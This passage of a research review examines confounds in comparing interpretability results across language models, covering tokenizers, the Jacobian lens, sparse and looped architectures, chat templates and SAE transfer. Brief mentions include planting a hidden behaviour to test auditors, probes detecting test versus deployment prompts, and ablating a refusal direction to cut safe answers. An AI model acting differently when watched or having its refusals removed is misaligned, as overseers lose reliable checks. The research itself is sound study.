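*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes a similar contrast in small models that write three-digit answers. Probes on the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer, could generally find all three digits when a model writes the whole answer as one token, but only the first digit when it writes one digit per token. The single-token model's next token contains more of the answer, so a researcher could mistake this difference for evidence that the model plans further ahead.

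The tokenizer alone produced these nearly all-or-nothing differences in probe results. In ordinary language, many more things can lead a model to form a concept, so the tokenizer's effect is likely smaller. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell African American English from standard American English in the activations of nine models with over 99% accuracy. Feeding the same models the text one character at a time lowered the accuracy but did not remove the difference. However, this control changed only the input to the trained models, which had still learned from text in their usual tokenization.

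SAE features may be more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that many features in a widely used set of SAEs mainly reflect simple patterns in the input, such as which token is present. It proposes adding a separate vector for each token to the reconstruction, so that the features can represent something else. If a large share of a dictionary's features only indicate which token is present, two otherwise similar models with different vocabularies will have different dictionaries.

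*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) provides at most weak evidence that tokenization has little effect. It compares the features active in a Gemma model when the same sentences appear in Latin and in Cyrillic script. Differences in token count did not predict how many features the two versions shared (r = 0.055), but the counts differed by only one or two tokens on average, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The study also used a single model, so it cannot show what training with another tokenizer would have done.

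### Fourteen models that differ in tokenizer

TokSuite is the best material for measuring the effect on general language models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the Llama-3.2-1B architecture, each with a different existing tokenizer, on the same mix of text in five languages. They also matched the starting weights, so any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same embedding in both models.

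They then tested how much accuracy each model lost when they altered easy multiple-choice questions in realistic ways, with typos, missing accents or unusual formatting. The average losses ranged from 17% to 27%. Four of the models show how little vocabulary size explained:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Average loss of accuracy | Loss with styled Unicode letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 17% | 51% |
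| ByT5 | 259 | 22% | 53% |
| XGLM | about 256,000 | 22% | 11% |
| Aya | about 256,000 | 26% | 58% |

TokenMonster did best overall, although its developer built its vocabulary from English text only. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because it splits a word in fewer different ways. It was also less accurate on the unaltered questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. XGLM has an advantage on styled letters because its tokenizer converts them to plain ones before they reach the model.

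Altıntaş and colleagues' conclusion that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size does depends heavily on one unusual tokenizer, TokenMonster. Three models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The losses for the other 13 tokenizers range from 22% to 27%, which is hardly wider than the range across model sizes.

Accuracy can vary more on other benchmarks. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tests the same models on English analogies, where guessing gives 25%. The model with mBERT's tokenizer scored 36%, and the other 13 scored between 70% and 82%.

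The models differ in more than their tokenizers. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 with Gemma-2's. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. Larger vocabularies also need larger embedding tables, so the total number of parameters differs. And existing tokenizers differ in several ways, so the suite can show that a tokenizer matters but not which of its properties is responsible.

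### Splitting a difference with a reference tokenizer

Antall and Saha's method addresses that last problem. Amharic builds many words from a root of consonants. The root s-b-r, for example, gives *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker"), and a root-based tokenizer can give both words the same root token. Such a tokenizer also cuts words into more pieces than a standard one does, so if it works better, either the shared root tokens or the extra pieces could be the reason.

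To separate them, Antall and Saha train a model with a third, "reference" tokenizer. It cuts every word into the same number of pieces as the root-based one but assigns the root tokens at random, so that related words no longer share one. Let S be a model's score, T the root-based tokenizer, B the standard one and T° the reference. Then

S(T) − S(B) = [S(T°) − S(B)] + [S(T) − S(T°)]

The first bracket is the effect of finer splitting, and the second is the effect of word structure. Both runs of the experiment averaged over each word's tokens, and the second run used new code and a different source of roots.

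| Effect on F1 | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Finer splitting | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Word structure | +4.86 | +4.65 |
| Total | +9.11 | +1.25 |

The effect of word structure was almost the same in both studies. The effect of finer splitting changed sign between them, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and nearly cancelled the benefit of word structure in the second study. Someone who saw only the total effect in that study would have concluded that roots made no clear difference.

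The same equation works if S is an explanation score or the accuracy of a sparse probe. It would show whether a model looks cleaner because its tokens are meaningful units or only because they are shorter. The method requires training a model with each tokenizer, so it can't compare two finished models from different developers. Antall and Saha also used models with only one to two million parameters and had root tokenizers for only one language.

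### Measuring internals on TokSuite

TokSuite's published results all concern behaviour. The weights of its 14 models are public, but nobody appears to have trained SAEs on the models or used probes or lenses to compare them. Doing so would show how much the tokenizer alone can affect the readability of a model's internals.

Researchers would train SAEs with several seeds on each of the 14 models, using the same text, and report the scores per token and per byte, with and without subtracting the scores for an untrained version of the model. The spread of scores across the models would show how much difference to expect from tokenizers in other comparisons. If the standard deviation were 0.02, for example, two models would often differ by 0.03 because of their tokenizers, and only a gap above about 0.055 would be unusual. A smaller gap between two released models with different tokenizers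 would not be evidence that they differ in some other way.

TokSuite has one model per tokenizer, so part of that spread would come from chance differences between training runs. A second collection of models could help estimate that part. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, and repeated the training with new seeds for five of them. Changing the tokenizer moved bits per byte more than changing the seed did in all 31 languages they studied. They built most of the tokenizers themselves and varied the design in a controlled way, so researchers could also use their models to find which property of a tokenizer affects a score.

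To compare only models of equal ability, researchers should match them on accuracy instead of bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into the loss from giving any of the listed options and the loss from choosing the right one among them. Across TokSuite's tokenizers, most of the variation was in the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy.

The models in both collections are small and have had no safety training, so a standard of comparison based on them would apply to general readability scores. To test whether tokenizers also affect audits, researchers could train the same hidden behaviour into all 14 TokSuite models and count the models in which an auditor finds it.

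## How architecture and size affect the comparison

Models from different developers usually differ in architecture and size as well as tokenizer. Following a single tool across several models can show how much this matters. For example, within months of the Jacobian lens's release, researchers had tried it on Claude, Qwen, GPT-2 and two unusual "looped" models, with very different results. Much of the variation seems to come from how they fitted the lens and which tasks they chose.

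### The Jacobian lens on Claude

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens at Anthropic in July 2026. Its matrix J, the average effect of a small change at one layer on the last layer, comes from derivatives. Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every number in a last-layer activation with respect to every number in h_ℓ,t. Averaging these tables over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens gives one matrix per layer:

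J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own final steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix W:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, the formula becomes the logit lens.

The main experiments on Claude used prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively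 later layers of Opus 4.5. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned last word "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning".

Gurnee and colleagues then used CKA to compare the lens's token directions across layers and found three blocks of layers. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. A long middle block held abstract content, and the last few layers mostly predicted the next token. The borders were more gradual in some models. The researchers warn that sampling only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the borders look sharper than they are.

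### Two replications on Qwen

The team that found the Chinese tokens in Qwen3.6-27B was also trying to replicate the Claude results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* gives a mixed picture:

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in multilingual and misspelled prompts | Replicated |
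| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant tokens ranked well above others |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |
| Blocks of layers | Four or five overlapping bands, "notably less clean" than Claude's |

The result on two-step facts is less positive than it looks. If a model first works out "France" and then answers "Paris", swapping the country should take effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Swapping the country did take effect earlier in Sonnet 4.5, by about 17%, but in Qwen, swapping the answer always had the stronger effect. Nanda and his colleagues suspect that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related that changing one partly changes the other.

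Qwen's internals may look messier than Claude's for several reasons other than a real difference between the models. The team fitted the lens on 25 texts instead of 1,000. This probably matters little for finding intermediate steps, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on only 10 texts beat the logit lens at this in Sonnet 4.5. They did not report the same check for the blocks of layers, and a noisier lens could well blur the borders between them. Analysing more of the layers would also blur these borders.

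The tasks also differed, because the Qwen team had to write new questions that their model could answer. They name the model's weaker ability and experimenter error as possible reasons for the failures on poetry and arithmetic. Arithmetic is also harder to test because many tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so a number like 21 may have no token of its own and therefore no direction in the lens. Even in Claude, swapping number words worked poorly.

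In a second study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used the same Qwen model with 1,000 texts to repeat eleven of Anthropic's experiments. Some results came much closer to Claude's. When they changed the item Qwen was about to name, the new item reached its top five outputs 69% of the time, compared with 59–88% in the original study. When they swapped one concept for another across many kinds of question, the answer changed to match in 42% of cases, compared with 40% in the original.

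On two-step facts, the swaps in Qwen succeeded in 47 of 90 cases (52%), slightly below Claude's range. But Qwen answered only 57 of those prompts correctly before the swaps, whereas Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of its own. Dividing 47 by 57 gives Qwen a success rate of about 82%, which is higher than Claude's. This adjustment is rough, because some successful swaps may have been on prompts Qwen originally got wrong, but it changes which model looks easier to steer.

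More texts did not fix all of Qwen's failures. It still could not report a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations, whereas Claude could in most trials. Wang and Reid did not repeat the poetry test, so the failure on that test remains unexplained.

### GPT-2, common tokens and outlier dimensions

The lens did far worse on GPT-2 small and medium, in an experiment by a self-described beginner who fitted it on only 30 texts, and later on 150. The experiment compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

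The choice of test explains much of this. Gurnee and colleagues report that in Claude, too, the Jacobian lens is worse at predicting the next token than the logit lens or the tuned lens, but the best of the three at finding intermediate steps. The logit lens also happens to suit GPT-2. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to explain because the average it uses includes effects on later positions. Still, both tests measure only how well a lens predicts words that the model goes on to write. They don't show whether the Jacobian lens can find unspoken steps in GPT-2, or whether such a small model takes any.

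The experiment is more useful for exposing two errors that could affect any comparison that ranks tokens. One involves token frequency. Both lenses end with the same unembedding step, which in GPT-2 favours common tokens whatever the activation contains. The correlation between this built-in advantage and the logarithm of token frequency was 0.66. With the advantage removed, the correct token's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000. A lens can therefore seem moderately good without extracting any information from the activation, and the size of the advantage may vary from model to model.

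The other error comes from outlier dimensions, a few positions in the activation vector where the numbers are far larger than elsewhere on almost any text. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens seemed to be the better lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. Counting the distinct top tokens is a quick way to catch this. Scoring a dummy lens that ignores the activation and always lists the most common tokens would also help.

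Activations at the start of a text are often unusually large, so researchers leave those positions out when fitting. In GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 positions improved the median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408. Nanda and his colleagues left out four positions in Qwen, while Wang and Reid left out 16 in every model, although a setting that suits one architecture may work poorly for another.

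### Why the lens weakens with distance

The average Jacobian can differ greatly from the Jacobian on any one text, because effects that point in different directions cancel. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the model's response to a small push along v. The factor ρ_τ measures how well the responses agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1.

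Suppose one direction produces a response of length 1 that is identical in 100 contexts, and another produces a response of length 3 that points in an unrelated direction each time. After averaging over the contexts, the first response still has length 1, while the second shrinks to about 3/√100, or 0.3. The lens therefore favours the first direction, although the second has three times the effect in any given context.

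Each additional layer can process the same push differently in different contexts, so cancellation tends to grow with the distance between the layer being read and the lens's target (the later state whose derivatives it averages). Wang and Reid found this in all three architectures they studied. Depth is therefore a confound, and larger models are usually deeper. The halfway point is 8 layers from the end in Llama-3.2-1B and 40 in Qwen2.5-72B. If the average response shrank by 5% per layer, a rate chosen only for illustration, 66% would remain in the small model and 13% in the large one. The large model would look harder to read even if it represented everything as cleanly as the small one.

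Something similar may have happened when Ostrow and colleagues compared four open models. The largest they discuss, Qwen3-14B, had fewer directions with strong and consistent effects than the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models may concentrate such directions in a smaller space, but they do not analyse the link with size. They took Jacobians from halfway through each model, so a longer path to the output could partly explain the difference.

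### Looped transformers and matched distance

Wang and Reid mainly studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Ouro-2.6B passes through its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers, and Wang and Reid used 16 repetitions.

The researchers first fitted the lens in the usual way, with the model's final state as the target. In Ouro's first three loops, this lens produced only punctuation. Someone who stopped there might have reported that the early loops contain no readable concepts. The researchers then fitted separate lenses with the state at the end of each loop as the target, because Ouro's training had made those states readable as tokens. Given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the new lens produced "Italy" in the second loop, although the prompt never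 mentions Italy.

To correct for this, they fitted every lens with the same procedure on the same 1,000 texts, and compared readings only at equal distances from each lens's own target. The spacing of the targets affected the results for Huginn. With four lenses along its depth, concepts appeared to build up from one repetition to the next. With twelve more, so that every layer was within one repetition of a target, the concept count stayed between 31 and 44 across eleven consecutive repetitions. The apparent build-up came from the later layers being closer to their targets.

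Qwen and Ouro differed even over similar distances, measured in layers. In Qwen, the average Jacobian carried "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it failed to carry "Italy" from one loop to the next, across 32 to 60 layers, although both loops contained the concept. The activation as a whole still came through better in Ouro than in Qwen. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into something close to tokens, and that the next loop works out the concepts again. The comparison rules out distance as the explanation, but it follows a single riddle and needs repeating.

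Interventions need the same care. Swapping a concept in one of Ouro's loops changed the answer in only 21–29% of cases, because later loops restored the original answer or the model had already settled on it. Swapping it in all three remaining loops raised this to 38%, close to Qwen's 42%. A researcher who intervened in only one loop might have concluded that Ouro was half as steerable as Qwen. A gap remained on two-step facts, where the number of successful swaps, as a share of the number of questions each model could answer, was about 60% for Ouro, 20% for Huginn and 82% for Qwen. Weaker ability alone therefore does not explain Huginn's low score.

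Matching distance is harder in an ordinary transformer. Moving the target to a middle layer shortens the path, but training has not made that layer readable through the unembedding matrix, as it has the ends of Ouro's loops. The study also used one released model of each kind, so Wang and Reid acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture from those of size and training recipe. They call for small models trained from scratch that differ only in how one loop connects to the next.

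### A sparse model against two dense baselines

Training from scratch allows much better controls. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small five-layer models on simple children's stories, with the same random seed and data order. The models differed in how many neurons the MLP had and how many could be active at once. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

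Their main sparse model had 8,192 neurons per layer, and only the eight strongest stayed active on each token. To measure readability, they ran the detection test on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 100 neurons per model, using ten active and ten inactive snippets for each neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Explanation score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
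| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The two baselines rule out different explanations. The equal-loss model predicts text as well as the sparse one, so the sparse model's higher score cannot be a side effect of better or worse prediction. But it has an eighth as many neurons, and wider models may have cleaner neurons simply because they have more room. The equal-width model removes that difference, though it predicts text better. The advantage over the equal-loss model then splits into two parts:

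0.866 − 0.605 = (0.667 − 0.605) + (0.866 − 0.667) = 0.062 + 0.199

By this estimate, about three-quarters of the advantage comes from limiting the active neurons and the rest from width. The larger part is more than five times its standard error.

That standard error covers only variation from the choice of neurons, because each model was trained once. It would also be useful to score an untrained version of each model. On average, a neuron in the sparse model is active on about one token in a thousand, so it could be easy to describe just because it responds to a single word. Korznikov and colleagues give examples that suggest otherwise, including neurons for loud sounds and for the moral at the end of a story. They also found all 20 neurons they inspected by hand to be interpretable.

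To test what happens when the same computation has to fit into fewer neurons, they also trained a dense 1,024-neuron replacement for one 8,192-neuron MLP. The replacement reproduced the original's outputs fairly accurately, but each of its neurons mixed the roles of roughly 150 sparse neurons. One combined body parts with expressions of time, among other things. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same function even when one is far easier to interpret neuron by neuron.

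Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI have smaller circuits, which supports the same conclusion, though their sparsity is in the connections between neurons, not in how many neurons are active. Both groups used small models and narrow material, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. Sparser activation may require only a modest increase in width. A formula fitted to the 35 models suggests that an MLP with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss.

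### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another sense, because each token uses only a few sub-networks. Herbst and colleagues found these models cleaner than dense ones. Korznikov and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that the models' active units still respond to several unrelated things. Both claims can be true, because a model may be cleaner than a dense one and still be far from clean.

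A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters on any token. A dense model can match its total parameter count or the number used per token, but not both, and matching either may leave the two models with different losses. A fair comparison would include three dense baselines, one matched on total parameters, one on parameters used per token, and one on loss.

The number of neurons searched also affects the comparison. Suppose that how well neurons track a concept follows the same normal distribution in both models. The best of 10,000 neurons would then be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 640,000, spread over 64 sub-networks, would be about 4.8 above. The larger model would have a better top neuron even though its typical neuron tracks the concept no better. Searching an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each model would remove this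 advantage, but testing the best neurons on new text would not.

### Separating size from architecture

The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on sparsity. Swaps worked better in Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, but no better in Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the structure they found depends on size. Wang and Reid tried to count how many words from a list each model held at once. Using the lens, they counted 2.4 in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen, by far the largest of the three models. A different counting method roughly doubled or tripled every figure. They conclude that the counts reflect how much the lens can read and are weak evidence of what the models hold.

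Madsen and colleagues controlled the comparison better by training two kinds of language model, each with and without a built-in module of labelled concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. In the models with the module, every interpretability measure improved with scale. For instance, larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, and their word choices depended more on them. These measures largely track what the training rewarded, and larger models usually do better at whatever they are trained on. The result is encouraging for models built this way, but it does not show that ordinary models become more interpretable as they grow.

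A family of ordinary models that share a tokenizer, training data and design, such as Pythia, would provide a better test. Size and ability still rise together within a family, but saved checkpoints can separate them. Researchers could compare three models: a small model at the end of training, a checkpoint of a large model with the same loss as the small one, and the large model at the end of training. If the first two scored alike and the third scored higher, the improvement would come from ability or longer training. If the large model's checkpoint scored higher than the small model, size itself would matter.

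Testing architecture in the same experiment would require training a sparse or looped version at each size, with several seeds, and scoring every model at equal lens distance on questions that all the models can answer. An architectural advantage that persisted at every size, against both equal-loss and equal-width baselines, would be real. If the advantage shrank as the models grew, results from five-layer models would be a poor guide to the models that developers release. Researchers could start with the 35 models from the sparse transformer study, which are already published with checkpoints at every tenth of training. Those models have only one seed and one depth, so they can test the effect of width but not of adding layers.

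## How instruction tuning and chat templates affect the comparison

Even when researchers compare an instruction-tuned model only with its own base model, they have to decide how to format the text they give to each. The tuned model learned to answer requests inside its chat template and may behave unusually without it. The base model's training data contained few or no examples of the template's special tokens, so it may break down when they appear in its input. Using the same format for both therefore puts one model at a disadvantage, but the inputs are no longer identical if each model gets its own format.

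### Choosing a format

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* uses activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same tokens. The official chat template often broke the base model, so the researchers marked conversation turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". They were not sure that this was principled. Some of the chat model's features might respond mainly to the official special tokens, and a crosscoder trained without those tokens would miss those features. The researchers decided against giving the template to the chat model alone because the two models would then have had different tokens before the same text.

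*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B-Base on raw prompts with the tuned model in its chat template, because the base model produced gibberish in the chat format. On introspective questions, "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of tuning and template. It suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matching format, but does not test this.

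*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) removes part of the difference in prompt format by giving both versions of Llama-3.1-8B prompts with the same phrasing, though only the tuned version also gets a chat template. Seven of the ten early attention heads with the largest effects were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten late ones. The tuned model's strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), which could be due to the tuning or to the template. The overlap is easier to trust, because a difference in format would be more likely to hide shared heads than to produce a false overlap.

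Probe results can vary with the chat template even for a single model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in GPT-OSS-20B. The best probe did substantially better with the default template than with two substitutes. Running a model in an improvised template could therefore make its internals look less readable than they are.

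*LLM DNA* (2025) uses summaries of models' answers to predict which models are related, and its accuracy rose by 1–3% when tuned models received raw prompts without the chat template. The gain appeared with every text encoder tested, but it is smaller than the reported spread of about 5 points. Raw prompts may help simply by making tuned models act more like their base models, which is useful for tracing ancestry but less useful for learning how a tuned model works in normal use.

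### Two models in two formats

Researchers can avoid choosing by running both models in both formats. Suppose they train a new probe for the same concept in each of the four conditions, using the same sentences, and get these invented accuracies:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Tuned model | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The four numbers allow several comparisons, and each answers a different question.

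| Comparison | Difference | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its own format | 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10 | Is the concept easier to read in the tuned model, when each model runs as people normally use it? |
| Both on plain text | 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02 | Did tuning make the concept easier to read in ordinary text? |
| Both in the template | 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 | How far apart are the models on templated text, including any harm the template does to the base model? |
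| Interaction | 0.20 − (−0.02) = 0.22 | How much does the effect of tuning depend on the format? |

The +0.10 can be divided between tuning and the template in more than one way. Starting from the base model on plain text, tuning changes the accuracy by −0.02, and adding the template then changes it by +0.12. If the template is added first, it changes the accuracy by −0.10, and tuning then changes it by +0.20. Both orders end at 0.90, so a researcher who has only the +0.10 cannot tell whether tuning made the concept easier to read.

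With 1,000 independent test sentences per condition, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.025, so an interaction of 0.22 would be clear evidence that the format matters. The difference on plain text would have a standard error of about 0.018, so a difference of −0.02 could easily be chance.

Published studies seldom test both base and tuned models in both completion and chat formats. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) covers three of the four combinations, querying base models by completion and tuned models by both chat and completion. It reports scores of 0.88 for the base version of Gemma 3 27B and 0.59 for the tuned version. Querying the tuned model both ways helps to separate a loss of recall from an effect of the chat format. Calculating the interaction between tuning and format would also require querying the base model in the chat template.

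*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tests all four combinations of model and format for Qwen2.5, measuring how well each model's preferences match a reference ordering. The tuned model was ahead of its base model at every size in both formats. The size of the difference depended on the format, however, and the average margin was much larger in the template for the tuned 3B and 7B models. Both studies measure behaviour, but a similar grid would be just as easy to run for explanation scores or probes.

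### Using the base model's SAE on the tuned model

The choice of SAE raises a similar problem. A comparison that uses one SAE for both models is fair only if the SAE works equally well on each.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on base and chat models and then swapped them. All the SAEs learned from plain web text without a template. The main measure was how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations:

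loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, L_clean was 1.70 and L_zero was 10.37. L_SAE was 1.80 with the base model's SAE and 1.78 with the chat model's own SAE, so both SAEs recovered about 99% of the gap between L_zero and L_clean.

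This measure makes the transfer look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Kissane and colleagues themselves call that baseline very unrealistic. The base SAE explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE, and it used 126 active features per token, compared with 101. Someone who used the base SAE for both models could conclude that tuning had made the activations less sparse.

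They also left out the largest activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the first token and at newlines. Including them lowered the variance explained by the base SAE to 32%. Many chat templates put newlines around each turn, so templated text may contain more of these difficult positions. Training the base SAE further on 5 million tokens raised the variance explained to 65%, close to the 69% that the chat model's own SAE reached after 800 million tokens.

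In the first version of Gemma 2B, the transfer failed completely. On the tuned model's replies to instructions, the base SAE had 371 active features per token, while the tuned model's own SAE had 79. The loss recovered was −54%:

(12.73 − 19.45) / (12.73 − 0.32) = −0.54

The negative value means that replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing them with zeros. The tuned model's own SAE recovered 97% on the same replies, so an SAE can reconstruct the tuned model's activations. The template is unlikely to be the main cause, because the base SAE recovered only 25% even on plain web text. Kissane and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is the weights, which tuning had changed unusually much in this model.

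*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found the same contrast in models fine-tuned for programming and mathematics. Base-model SAEs did much worse on a Gemma 2B fine-tuned to write Python, but still worked well on a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. However, the Python model was fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned Gemma, so it may have inherited the problem from that model.

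### Old features in new places

A base SAE can work on a tuned model even if tuning has changed which features are active. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, call this change "drift" and argue that tuning mostly reuses concepts the base model already has. They trained SAEs on six base models, then changed first the text and then the model, measuring the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained. Switching the base models from web text to chat text increased this share by about 5%, and switching to the chat models added another 2–3%. By this estimate, the text caused about two-thirds of the increase and tuning caused the rest. Comparing a base model on web text with a tuned model on chat text would make the whole increase look like an effect of tuning.

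The Qwen2.5 models showed little decline at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. "Base model" may therefore mean something different in each family, and the effect of tuning in one family may not reliably predict its effect in another.

To test for drift, they ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13–17% of them. At these tokens, the SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, and the share of active features common to both was only 0.1 to 0.5. These results fit the idea that tuning activates existing features in new contexts, but selecting tokens this way makes both results more likely. Selecting for a large distance lowers the error ratio,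 and activations that differ more tend to have fewer features in common.

Galichin and colleagues' case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is confounded by the chat template. They looked for SAE features that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. They then used the top 64 features from each model, only five of which were in both sets, to build two approximations of the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's features lowered the chat model's share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%.

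The chat model is read at the last token of its template, but the base model is read at an ordinary newline. The features may therefore differ because of tuning, the template, or the different roles of the two positions. Reading the chat model at an ordinary newline too would help separate these explanations. The intervention is still good evidence that features learned from a base model can describe refusal in a chat model.

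Chopra (2026) reports in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that fine-tuning also disturbs features unrelated to its purpose. Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already instruction-tuned, and trained copies on logical inference, mathematics, tool use and refusing harmful requests. In a late layer of the copy trained on logical inference, the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the original model, but the similarity of their SAE features fell to 0.56.

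A large component shared by all activations could explain the contrast. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 5 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that carries the content. If fine-tuning replaces the content vector with another of length 1 that is perpendicular to both, the content has changed completely, but the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 25/26, or about 0.96. High similarity between activations is therefore weak evidence that their features are similar.

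The evidence about which features changed is weaker. Programming features were 4 of the 10 most disturbed features (40%) in the late layer of the inference model and 5 of 20 (25%) in the mathematics model. Chopra does not compare these shares with the share of programming features in the whole SAE. The claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is based on 30 disturbed features in an early layer and 10 in a late one. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals reflect only three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

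### Features that respond to the template

The worry about missing features in the Gemma 2 crosscoder was justified. Minder and colleagues trained an improved crosscoder on the same pair of models and kept the template's special tokens. Of the features exclusive to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on those tokens.

These features do more than detect the template. One was active at the marker that ends the user's turn, but mainly when the user had asked about the model's experiences or emotions. The chat model seems to gather information about the request at template tokens before it replies. Minder and colleagues then repeated their earlier test, in which base-model activations pass through the chat model's later layers, but this time they substituted the chat model's activations at template tokens. This brought the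 predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the exclusive features did. Part of the gap remained, so activations at template tokens do not account for all the effects of tuning.

A researcher who compares the base and tuned models without the chat template may miss features that help determine how the tuned model answers. If the template is included, almost anything the tuned model represents at the template tokens can look exclusive to that model, because the base model never learned to use those tokens.

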